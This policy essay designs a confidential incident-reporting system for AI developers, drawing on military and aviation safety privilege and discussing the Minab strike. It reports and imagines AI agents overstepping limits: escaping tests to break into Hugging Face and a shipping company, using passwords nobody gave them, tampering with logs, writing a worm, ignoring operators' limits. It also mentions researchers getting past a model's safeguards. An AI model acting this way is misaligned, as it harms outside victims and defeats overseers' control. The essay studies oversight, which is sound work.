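In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a stricter system for the most extreme dangers. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of events such as a major cyberattack. The developer would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument. A government agency could examine the model and the company's documents,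 and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. None of the six components in Ortega's outline is a promise to the company or its staff.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports, and reports from the public. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents. Dixon and Frase favor this combination partly because many incidents went unrecorded when hospitals relied on voluntary reporting.

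*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a fully voluntary, confidential reporting hub, probably at NIST, that would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points to the European aviation regulation that combines a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of the person who reports. It suggests a similar approach for the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems.

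| Proposal | Who reports | What the reporter gets | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Developers must, including for near misses and incidents in testing | Possible safe harbor for early, candid reports | Independent investigators, if the event is serious enough |
| Ortega | Developers must, after releasing a model | No promise | A government agency that can order changes |
| Dixon and Frase | Companies must report some incidents, and anyone may report others | No privilege among the main recommendations | An independent agency that makes recommendations |
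| Croxton and colleagues | Anyone may | Confidentiality, and protection for whistleblowers | The hub's staff, who can follow up credible threats |
| Pustozerova and colleagues | Providers of high-risk systems must | Non-punitive treatment and removal of identifying details | Left to existing EU rules |

The proposals differ in how much power they would give an investigator. Ortega's agency could get a dangerous fault repaired everywhere, while Dixon and Frase's could only recommend the repair. But an engineer who explained her mistake to Ortega's agency would be talking to people who could impose costs on her employer.

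They also differ on whether to cover testing. Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released systems, so it would exclude an unreleased model that escaped from a test. GovAI explicitly includes training, evaluation and internal use.

The European suggestion leaves open who would be protected. The aviation regulation protects individual pilots, controllers and mechanics, but the AI Act requires companies to report. Non-punitive treatment of a company could mean anything from keeping its report out of court to excusing it from a fine.

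### What starts the process

The Air Force promises witnesses confidentiality only after a mishap, which requires injury or damage. An AI agent may enter a stranger's network and leave, and its developer may need weeks to find out whether it did any harm. If the promise of confidentiality depended on harm, investigators could not tell an engineer they interview during those weeks whether the promise applied to her.

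For an AI company, the trigger should therefore be what the agent did. The federal guidance of October 2026 already defines control incidents this way, but a list of examples would make the definition easier to apply. The list could include an agent reaching a system outside its test, using a password nobody gave it, or tampering with its own logs. Near misses would also count, unlike in the Air Force.

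Companies would look for gaps in the list. Wei and Heim describe state laws that required companies to report stolen data unless it was encrypted. Companies did not report thefts of encrypted data even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

Ortega's trigger has a similar weakness, because the developer writes the argument that determines what it must report. A vague argument makes few claims that an event could weaken, so the developer would have less to report.

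The system also needs a rule for what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody has settled when an AI incident begins and ends, or whether repeats of the same failure count once or many times. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, for example. A sensible rule would be to open one file for events with a shared cause and record in it how many agents took part and how often they tried.

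### Who receives the report

In the military, a commander appoints the safety board, which takes control of the wreckage. An AI company that investigates itself has no such superior, so it needs a custodian, an outside body that receives and holds the confidential reports.

Croxton and colleagues prefer to house the hub at NIST, which works closely with companies and does not regulate them. They compare its role to NASA's in aviation. But the hub's staff might share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps to minimize retribution against the companies that reported them. NASA normally keeps pilots' names from the FAA, so companies reporting to the hub might have less protection than pilots do.

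#### Can the custodian demand answers?

A military commander can order a mechanic to attend an interview and lock the maintenance records before anyone alters them, but a custodian that relies on voluntary disclosure gets only what a company chooses to send.

A confidential reporting system can fail to attract companies even when the organization running it has a reputation for keeping secrets. The US Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroads took part, according to Wei and Heim. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

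Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing. Developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training. Labor unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs, but the AI industry has almost no unions. Investigators at OpenAI in summer 2026 depended on the company's invitation, and OpenAI picked the first transcripts they received.

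Compulsion also has limits, because the custodian can obtain logs with an order but not an engineer's hunches. It would therefore need the power to demand a company's records, with a penalty for withholding or destroying them, and the power to promise confidentiality to the people who explain them.

The NTSB, which can compel testimony but cannot regulate anyone, is a better model than NASA for the first power. Wei and Heim report that its independence makes companies more willing to join its investigations, and that participating gives them access to information about the accident. An AI custodian would differ from the NTSB mainly in keeping some witness statements secret.

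Only a law could give the custodian both powers. Without a law, companies could set up a voluntary custodian by contract, but they would probably send it the incidents that worried them least.

### Protect the engineer or the company?

When the Air Force promises a mechanic confidentiality, the promise protects him from the Air Force itself. A dead pilot's family usually can't successfully sue the Air Force anyway, because the *Feres* doctrine bars such lawsuits. But when an AI company promises an engineer confidentiality, it also hides evidence that someone could use against the company.

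The engineer's protection is easier to justify. Her employer should not be able to read her statement, ask what she said or punish her for it. The custodian could remove her name, but if only three people were on duty that night, her manager could still guess who had spoken. She should also be able to bring her own lawyer instead of the company's.

Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The survey measured stated intentions, not actual reporting. Physicians can also be sued personally by patients, whereas a victim of an AI agent will usually sue the company. If only the engineer were protected, she might be willing to talk, but her employer might still not let her write anything down.

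#### What would the company gain?

Suppose a developer's agent damages another business, which sues for $50 million (the numbers here are invented). If the plaintiff has only the logs, its chance of winning is 30 percent, so the developer's expected loss is $15 million. If the plaintiff can also read the developer's frank analysis of its own mistakes, the chance rises to 60 percent.

| What the developer does | Its expected loss in court | What other developers can learn |
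|---|---|---|
| Writes no analysis | $15 million | Little |
| Writes one without protection | $30 million | A lot |
| Writes one under privilege | $15 million | A lot |
| Writes one in return for immunity | Nothing | A lot |

Without protection, writing the analysis costs the developer $15 million, so it has a financial reason to stay silent unless the analysis would save it more than that by preventing future accidents. Privilege removes this cost but leaves the developer liable on the other evidence. Immunity would also remove the remaining $15 million in liability, leaving the developer with less reason to secure its tests.

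Privilege costs the victim an expected $15 million if the developer would have written an analysis anyway, and nothing if it would not have. Some companies will write frankly even without privilege, as OpenAI did when it published an account of its own missed signals.

Researchers use "safe harbor" for different arrangements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reduced penalties or immunity for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system, and this protection is closer to privilege. It also suggests penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

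The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a plan for government testing of new models in which the government evaluator could not block a release. It treats liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop. Under that plan, immunity from liability would remove one of the few remaining reasons for a company to delay a dangerous model.

The arrangement that best fits the military rule would protect the engineer's statement from everyone, including her employer, and keep the company's confidential analysis out of court. Neither the engineer nor the company would get immunity. A regulator could still reduce a fine for prompt reporting if it published the conditions in advance, as the FAA does.

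### What would be privileged?

Military investigators divide their reports into facts and privileged material. If an AI company did the same, most of the computer evidence would remain open to regulators and courts.

| Open to the accountability track | Privileged |
|---|---|
| The commands, messages and written reasoning that the agent produced during the test | A new run of the agent that the custodian sets up to test a theory |
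| The alert on the engineer's screen and the time she dismissed it | Her confidential explanation of why she dismissed it |
| Chat messages that staff sent during the incident | The custodian's notes on those messages |
| The instructions the company gave the agent | The custodian's finding that those instructions encouraged it to cheat |

An agent's logs are more detailed than an F-15's flight recorder, because they can include its written reasoning as well as its actions. Investigators might therefore not need confidential statements.

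Investigators could not answer every question from the logs alone. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends starting with the logs but argues that a complete investigation goes well beyond the immediate technical failure. It cites aviation, where investigators also study the organizational decisions that led to an accident, such as those about maintenance schedules and training. The logs might show that an agent had access to the internet, but not that a manager had approved it to save two days.

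People also notice things that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The study covered failures of live services rather than agents escaping from tests, so the share could be quite different in a laboratory.

#### The message in the chat

The privilege would protect less than some companies hope. If the engineer tells the custodian "we had seen this before", her statement is privileged. But a plaintiff can still use a message she sent to a colleague on the night of the incident saying the same thing, because that message is an ordinary record, like an entry in a maintenance log.

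Wei and Heim warn that firms may deliberately keep less documentation if they fear its use in litigation. A company could, for example, tell staff to put less in writing. A privilege would therefore need to come with a duty to preserve records.

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend keeping a record of everything the agent read, its reasoning, its tool use, and the identity and permissions it was using. EU law requires logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which they think may be too short to recognize an attack that unfolds slowly. A web page that misled an agent may change before anyone investigates, so the company should save a copy of what the agent saw.

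Logs on the open track can't always be published in full, because they may contain customers' data, working passwords or instructions for an attack. A regulator could read the full logs, and the public could read a version without those details.

### What does the regulator get?

An Air Force safety board gives the accident board its factual material and the names of its witnesses, but not what they said in confidence. NASA is more protective, removing whatever could identify the pilot before the FAA sees an ordinary report. The FAA therefore has to catch violations through other sources, such as radar.

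An AI regulator has no equivalent of aviation radar for detecting incidents independently. Unless a victim notices something, the only record of what an agent did may be on its developer's servers. If the custodian kept those logs secret, the accountability track could have nothing to investigate. The military rule therefore suits AI better than NASA's does, though it makes reporting less attractive to companies and strengthens the case for a legal duty to report.

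The developer should send complete copies of its records to the custodian and the regulator at the same time, so that neither has to rely on a selection of them. Giving the custodian a copy of a record would not make it privileged. Otherwise a company could hide an embarrassing email by attaching it to a safety report.

The regulator would have to use different staff, conduct its own interviews and reach its own conclusions. The custodian could not suggest which email to look for, because that would be using the engineer's confidential statement to help build the case against her.

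### When would the protection end?

A mechanic who lies to a safety board loses his protection, and an engineer who lies to the custodian should lose hers.

Crime is harder to deal with. The military requires safety investigators to suspend their work if they find criminal conduct that helped cause a mishap. If a person had broken into Hugging Face the way OpenAI's agents did, the police would probably treat it as a crime. Excluding anything that looks like a computer crime from AI safety investigations would therefore exclude most escapes by AI agents.

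The exception should therefore depend on what people did. An engineer who misread an alert and let a test continue would keep her protection, but she would lose it if she let the test continue knowing that the agent was attacking a hospital. A manager who deleted logs to hide the attack would also lose protection. In disputed cases, a judge could read the statement privately and decide, as US judges do with military safety reports. The judge could also release a statement that a criminal defendant needed.

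The safe harbor in *Frontier AI Auditing* would exclude certain serious cases as well as bad faith. Those exclusions are reasonable for a rule that can excuse a company from punishment, but a privilege should cover serious cases, because investigators need frank witnesses most after a serious accident. The Air Force, for example, can promise witnesses confidentiality even after a fatal accident.

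The custodian should also break confidentiality when there is an immediate danger. If an engineer revealed that an agent still had access to a hospital's computers, the custodian would have to warn the hospital, even if the warning made it obvious who had spoken.

### How would the lessons spread?

After a crash, the Air Force can send its findings to every F-15 base and track the repairs. No one has that authority over all AI developers, and the people who most need one developer's findings may work for a competitor.

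In Europe, a company may keep what it learns from an AI incident to itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the AI Act requires providers of AI systems to investigate incidents but does not specifically require them to report what they find. The code of practice goes further for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) warns that when incident reports stay inside a company, outsiders can neither analyze them nor hold the developer accountable.

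The military also shares lessons from accidents after removing details that would identify them. Removing those details would rarely conceal which AI company had an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology estimates that there are roughly five leading AI labs, and their employees would recognize one another's incidents. The custodian should therefore protect people's names without trying to hide the company's.

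Competitors should not receive everything, though. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending information about a model's architecture and training only to governments. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards. The paper acknowledges that these categories overlap, because a training method that makes a model safer may also be commercially valuable.

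Under the proposed principle of reciprocity, only developers that contribute information would receive it. This gives companies a reason to join, but a small developer that hasn't contributed could run the same dangerous test without being warned. A better rule would send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve the detailed analysis for companies that contribute and agree to use it only for safety. The custodian should also track whether developers make the recommended repairs, as the military does.

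### An agent gets into a shipping company

Suppose Congress has created this system by 2027. On March 1, an AI developer is testing how well an agent writes software. The agent finds a password left exposed online, uses it to enter a shipping company's servers, and copies a customer list.

On March 3, a monitoring tool flags the connection. The engineer on night duty dismisses the alert and lets the test run. The deadlines start on March 9, when a colleague checking the results notices the shipping company's address in the logs and realizes what happened.

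| Date | Shipping company | Custodian | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | A phone call identifying the server and the password | A first notice from the developer | The same notice | Nothing yet |
| March 10 | A list of what the agent opened and copied | A full copy of the records | A full copy of the records | Nothing yet |
| March 15 | Updates on any remaining danger | A confidential interview with the engineer | Her name, but not what she said | A notice that an agent entered an outside system |
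| March 19 | The custodian's warning to other developers | Replies from developers that have seen similar behavior | The warning | The warning, without details that would help an attacker |
| April 8 | The factual report | Comments on the facts from both companies | The factual report | The factual report, without customers' data |
| June 7 | The recommendations | The developer's plan for repairs | The recommendations and the plan | The recommendations and the developer's response |

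The shipping company can change the password on March 9 without waiting to learn the cause. The system does not help with the eight days before that, six of which passed after the engineer dismissed the alert.

In her interview, the engineer says she had seen fourteen similar alerts that week, all harmless. Her manager had told the team in conversation not to stop a test unless they were certain of a breach. The custodian can now look for the same pattern at other companies. To address the problem without revealing what she said, it recommends that tests stop automatically when an agent contacts an unapproved address.

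The regulator can tell from the logs when she dismissed the alert and how many alerts came before it. It can interview her on the record, but she may decline to incriminate herself. It can also question the manager. If he denies giving the instruction and nobody wrote it down, the regulator may never be able to prove he gave it, even though the custodian has heard about it.

The shipping company may face the same difficulty if it sues. It can use the logs to show what the agent took and that the developer ignored an alert, which might be enough to win. But it can't use the engineer's statement to show that ignoring alerts was the manager's policy. The promise makes the shipping company's case harder for no benefit if the engineer would have told the truth in court anyway. But if she would otherwise have told no one, other developers learn something useful and the shipping company is no worse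 off.

### A dangerous ability, but no incident

On April 12, the same developer tests an unreleased model on a sealed network. The model writes a worm that changes its methods as it spreads. The safeguards keep the worm inside the network, and nobody makes a mistake.

A system designed around accidents has no obvious place for this result. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns against treating information sharing and incident reporting as the same thing, because a mechanism built for one may suit the other badly. Several parts of the process would need to change:

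| | The shipping company case | The worm |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | The agent's behavior | A test result that crosses a limit set in advance |
| The most sensitive material | What people say about their decisions | The worm's code and the instructions that produced it |
| Who needs to know first | The victim | Government specialists and people who can repair the vulnerable software |
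| How outsiders check it | They compare logs and testimony. | They repeat the test. |

Ortega's national security case would be a useful trigger for reports if developers had to write one before testing began. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help someone without cybersecurity training find and exploit software flaws. The developer would then have to report any test that contradicted the claim, even if nothing had gone wrong. Somebody outside the company would have to check that the claims were specific enough for a test to contradict.

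The usual division between public facts and private analysis would also have to change. After a crash, the Air Force can publish a photograph of the crossed rods but keeps the investigators' reasoning secret. Publishing the worm would be reckless, but explaining how the developer tested for it could help other companies find the same ability in their own models.

Kolt and colleagues propose telling governments, participating developers and independent experts about dangerous abilities even when no incident has occurred. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have already agreed to share such findings, though the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they do so. For the worm, other developers could receive a description of the test and the safeguards that worked, while only government specialists and a few people repairing the affected software would see the code.

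The engineer probably has no mistake to confess, and so would gain little from a promise of confidentiality. The company may still fear losing customers or giving ideas to competitors. Confidentiality can deal with those fears, and the government could classify the code if it posed a threat to national security.

Privilege could make it harder to hold a developer responsible for ignoring a known danger. Suppose the developer reports the worm in confidence on April 13 and releases the model in June without fixing the problem, and a customer uses the model to attack a hospital in July. If the April report were privileged, the developer could argue that the hospital may not use it to prove that the developer knew of the danger. The date and main finding of the test should therefore remain available to regulators and courts, even while the worm's code stays secret.

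The custodian could also check the result by running the same model on another sealed network to see whether it writes a worm, an option crash investigators lack because they cannot crash the same F-15 again. If the developer had understated the danger, the second test might reveal that without a confession. The custodian would need access to the model, its settings and the original instructions, and a network secure enough to contain whatever the model wrote.

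## Could defense agencies use it for their own AI?

AI companies would need a new law to get a safety privilege, but the armed forces already have one. They could use it now for some failures of their own AI, such as the crash of an autonomous drone. Other failures fall outside the rules because they cause no damage. Military secrecy can also keep lessons from the people who need them, including the company that built the AI.

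### When does an AI failure count as a mishap?

The Department of Defense instruction on mishaps sorts them into six broad categories: aviation, weapons, space, motor vehicles, ground and afloat. None is specifically for AI, but an AI failure can still qualify as a mishap. An official has to decide whether the event caused death, injury, illness or property damage and, if so, whether that outcome was intended. Unintended harm is normally a mishap, whether a person or a computer made the mistake.

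Suppose the Air Force has an armed drone that an AI model flies.

| What happens | Is it a mishap? |
|---|---|
| The drone crashes into a hangar on a routine flight. | Yes |
| The drone starts to attack a friendly truck, and an operator stops it in time. | No, but the Air Force may treat it as a near miss. |
| In a test, the drone destroys the old tank it was supposed to destroy. | No, because the Air Force intended the damage. |
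| In a test, the drone unexpectedly swerves and injures a technician. | Yes |
| The manufacturer's staff, working without direct military supervision, crash a prototype the company still owns. | Generally not, unless the crash injures Pentagon personnel or damages Pentagon property |
| An AI agent copies files from a military network without permission. | Probably not |

After the crash into the hangar, safety investigators could promise confidentiality to the engineer who had updated the drone's software. They could not do so if she reported the same software fault after the operator saved the truck, because the Air Force does not allow such promises in hazard investigations.

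The copied files probably don't count as property damage because the instruction defines it as damage to "facilities, equipment, property, or materiel" and does not mention data. Copying a file also leaves nothing to repair. The same act could be a control incident under the federal guidance of October 2026.

Investigators may not know at first whether the rules apply. The instruction exempts damage from enemy action and sabotage, so if a hacker steered the drone into the hangar, the crash might not count as a mishap.

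A separate Department of Defense policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), sets rules to reduce the risk that an autonomous weapon will attack something its operators did not intend. It requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve many new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces use them. Officials must also keep monitoring these weapons in case a change in the design or the surroundings calls for more tests.

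But the directive covers only weapons, and it excludes AI for cyber operations and unarmed vehicles. It would not cover a military version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it probably would not cover software that recommends targets but does not fire at them.

AI developers can already report incidents to one defense agency, the NSA, under the October guidance. A Pentagon official is designing another channel for them. The Pentagon may also have unpublicized internal channels for reporting failures of its own AI.

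### Two kinds of secrecy

Classification can keep facts secret even when the safety privilege does not cover them. For example, officials must check even an animation of a drone's raw flight data for national security secrets before they release it.

Suppose investigators find that the drone's AI model mistakes a certain kind of truck for a missile launcher when the sun is low. Anyone who wants to read that finding has to get past both barriers.

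| Reader | Under the safety privilege | If the finding is also classified |
|---|---|---|
| The company that built the model | May read it for a stated safety purpose, if the company and its staff sign nondisclosure agreements | Only staff with security clearances and a need to know may read it. |
| An ally that flies the same drone | May read it if the two countries have agreed to protect and exchange such findings | US officials must also approve giving that country the secret. |
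| Another US agency that uses the model | May read it under a similar agreement | Its staff need clearances too. |
| The leaders of the armed services committees in Congress | May read it at a briefing, but may not keep a copy or tell other members | The briefing has to be secure. |
| The family of someone the drone killed | May not read it | They may not learn the classified facts either. |

The company also has to agree to use privileged findings only to meet the requirements of its contract. If it sells a version of the model to another customer, its engineers could know about a flaw and be unable to use that knowledge to fix the other version.

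Deleting names and dates from a safety report can make it unprivileged, but doesn't declassify it. A flaw in an AI model may itself be classified, because an enemy who knew about it could, for example, trick a drone into wasting missiles on trucks. The Department of Defense may release the findings of safety reports on mishaps more than 30 years old, but by then nobody will be using the model.

Investigators could sometimes avoid this problem by writing a separate, unclassified warning. They might advise the company to test the model on box-shaped vehicles in low sunlight, without mentioning the drone or its mission.

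### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

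The US military was choosing targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and analyzes it with AI. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Within a month the number had reached 13,000.

News reports largely agree that old intelligence was one cause of the Minab school strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still showed the school building as part of a military base. In a July letter to the defense secretary, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) cited public reports that an analyst had questioned that assessment as early as 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings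 before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's finding that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The Pentagon's own software for developing targets contained such alerts.

#### Was AI to blame?

Maven's role is harder to establish. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, which could be true even if Maven recommended the site.

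The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had looked at whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. It also said that Anthropic's model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India.

International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly found several causes, including outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. The headline overstates the AI system's role by naming no other cause.

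Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems in the war had largely performed as programmed. Such systems can still contribute to a disaster. If a database lists a school as a barracks, Maven can recommend bombing it without any fault in the AI, and a planner with hundreds of targets to review may approve it without checking. To judge Maven's role, outsiders would need to know what it showed the planners, whether they saw the alert about old intelligence, and how long they spent on the decision.

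#### What the Pentagon has released

The Pentagon has not published answers to those questions. An unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026) that the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. Investigators planned to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike.

According to the CNN report, the findings reached Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quotes Central Command's leader saying in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end". *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress called for the results in July. The Pentagon still had not released them by late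 November, according to O'Connor. An official told CNN that the military needed more time because the failures went back years and involved many possible missteps. That may be true, but it would not have stopped the Pentagon from publishing an interim account.

Even the company that supplies an AI model may know little about its role in an incident. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If Claude did contribute, Anthropic would need to learn what went wrong before it could correct the problem.

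### What a safety investigation could not settle

It is unclear whether the mishap rules cover the Minab strike. The general definition of a mishap includes unplanned injury to outsiders caused by military activities. But the special rules for mistaken attacks, or "friendly fire", cover US and friendly forces and people working with them, not civilians in an enemy country.

A safety investigation could still have been useful. A planner who ignored the alerts might explain in confidence that there were too many to check, or that a superior had told him to keep up the pace. The military could then change the alerts or slow the approvals. Evidence of the outdated intelligence was emerging within a week of the strike, and US and Israeli forces went on to hit thousands more targets, so an early order to recheck old entries might have saved lives. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence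 review into Iran school strike*, which also draws on CNN, suggests that at least one part of the effort to learn from the strike was slow.

But the planner's explanation could also be evidence of a crime. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Antiwar.com's *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026). The mission also rejected the possibility that missiles aimed at a neighboring military site had hit the school by accident. That is compatible with the American officials' account that planners chose the building because they wrongly thought it was part of the base.

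"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The finding is still hard to dismiss as partisan, because the same experts accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

A safety board could not resolve the accusation. It might establish that planners skipped a check, but not whether their commander knew or whether the law required the check. Countries have a duty to investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces and to prosecute if the evidence supports it. If the Pentagon held only a privileged inquiry, it could learn who had ignored the alerts but be unable to use that information to prosecute them.

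The Pentagon would therefore need a separate accountability inquiry with first access to anyone suspected of a crime. Meanwhile, safety investigators could study the database, the alerts and the planners' workload without taking confidential statements from suspects. Both inquiries would need complete copies of Maven's records, including each alert and the name of whoever dismissed it.

### Buyer, tester and custodian

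After Minab, the Pentagon was investigating a strike that its own forces had carried out with software it had bought. It could have a similar conflict of interest if it became the custodian of AI companies' incident reports. A defense agency may want to buy a company's model, test it before release, use it in a war and receive confidential reports about its failures.

#### Testing before release

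President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), the order set up a voluntary review in which companies give the government access to powerful models for 30 days before release. It gave national security officials until August 1 to develop a classified benchmark for deciding which models the review covers. The order rules out any mandatory license.

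The White House announced the framework in early August, but the process itself is classified, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*. The framework excludes models that anyone can download and modify. The White House's cyber office explained it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Neither Spencer Fane nor Coleman identifies the agency that runs the tests, so their readers cannot tell whether that agency is also a customer.

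Anthropic had already faced government restrictions after a dangerous test result. In June, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and used the model to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Amazon reportedly told US officials. On June 12, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and could not check users' nationalities that quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone.

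Anthropic's own tests showed that weaker models could do the same things, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated. Commerce withdrew the controls almost three weeks later. In return, Anthropic agreed to quickly share information about ways around its safeguards and to give the government access to its most powerful models before release. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls but did not define what would trigger them.

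The Commerce Department is not a defense agency, and the government may have had good reason to worry about the models. But a company that found a similar weakness in its own model could reasonably fear that reporting it would force the model off the market. The liability relief that federal officials have reportedly discussed would address neither that fear nor the fear of losing a defense contract.

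#### The official who designs the reporting system

Emil Michael, who is designing the reporting process for AI companies, is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Under Directive 3000.09, the under secretary also oversees developmental testing of autonomous weapons and must approve many of them before formal development.

Suppose a company tells Michael's office in confidence that its model ignored its operators' limits during a test, and the next week Michael has to decide whether to approve a weapon that would use the same model. He would have good reason to reject the weapon, and rejecting it might even count as using the report for safety. But the company would have lost a sale because it was candid. If he approved the weapon, outsiders might suspect that he had played down the report because the Pentagon wanted the technology.

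A separate dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic could worsen that suspicion. According to *Pentagon probes AI role after US strike on Iranian school*, from the news aggregator Particle News, Anthropic refused to license its models for unrestricted use, arguing that current models were not reliable enough for lethal decisions. An incident report about Claude could strengthen that argument, but the Pentagon could also cite it as a reason to buy from a competitor. Anthropic would have to consider both before deciding how much to disclose.

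A government customer can also be too friendly to its supplier. Akram-Boshar (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* that the Trump administration had defended in court a data center belonging to Elon Musk's AI company by pointing out that the government had used the company's AI for strikes on Iran. An agency that depends on a model in wartime may not want to publicize the model's faults or have it taken offline for repairs.

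### The case for defense custody

Defense agencies have skills and equipment that a new civilian custodian would take years to build. If a company's model writes a computer worm, somebody has to store the code, run it safely and work out which systems it threatens. The NSA has secure networks, staff with clearances and long experience with malware. Its analysts might also recognize that a foreign government was already using similar code.

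The armed forces have also spent decades keeping safety statements away from disciplinary investigators. A civilian agency would have to learn to do that, and it would need its own clearances to handle a serious cyber weapon or a failure in a classified system.

The NSA has the expertise, but it also has a conflict of interest because it both protects American computers and breaks into foreign ones. If the worm exploited a flaw that nobody else knew about, the agency might want to keep the flaw for its own use rather than have it fixed.

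Splitting AI companies' reports would keep most of the benefits. A civilian custodian could hold the engineers' statements and send only the worm's code to a defense laboratory, under an agreement to use it only for safety. The laboratory would tell the custodian what the worm could do and which software needed repair. It would not need to know which engineer had made a mistake, and the Pentagon officials who negotiate contracts would see neither the statements nor the code.

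That arrangement would be harder to use for the Pentagon's own AI, because even the existence of a system may be classified. For these systems, the services could keep their safety investigations but choose investigators from outside both the office that bought the AI and the command that used it. They would also need to investigate serious near misses as thoroughly as crashes. If an operator has to stop a drone from attacking a friendly truck, other crews need to know about the AI's error before their next flight.

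## What would the public lose, and what could limit the loss?

Confidentiality would keep more from some people outside an AI company than from others. In the imagined break-in at the shipping company, the AI developer telephones the shipping company to warn it, but the customers on the copied list might hear nothing, and a member of Congress might see only a number in an annual report.

### People harmed and people still at risk

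A victim who doesn't know about an intrusion can't change a password or ask for compensation. When OpenAI finally told the Australian government about the Medicare breach, it emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. A confidential channel could make such failures more common if companies thought telling the custodian was enough.

Even a victim who gets prompt notice may not learn why the test went wrong, and may need to know that to win a lawsuit. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without permission, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted by itself. The victim might instead have to sue for negligence, which, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), would mean showing that the company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. A candid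 analysis of the failed test would cover much of this, but a privilege would prevent the victim from using it.

People may still be using a model whose dangerous test results are kept confidential. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person. If a developer had seen its model do something similar in a test and reported it only in confidence, a user like him would have no reason to limit what the agent could access. He could also be held partly responsible, since a court may divide legal responsibility between the developer and the user who set the task.

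### Rival developers and outside researchers

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* points out that a flaw in one general-purpose AI system is often present in similar systems. If the developer that finds the flaw doesn't warn its rivals, their users are in danger too.

Public disclosure can also prompt other companies to check their systems. In a reader comment on Accascina's CircleID article, Justin Flores wrote that Anthropic had not been looking at its logs until OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. If he is right, OpenAI's announcement helped uncover incidents at a competitor. A confidential warning might have done the same, but no customer or journalist would have known to ask whether Anthropic had checked.

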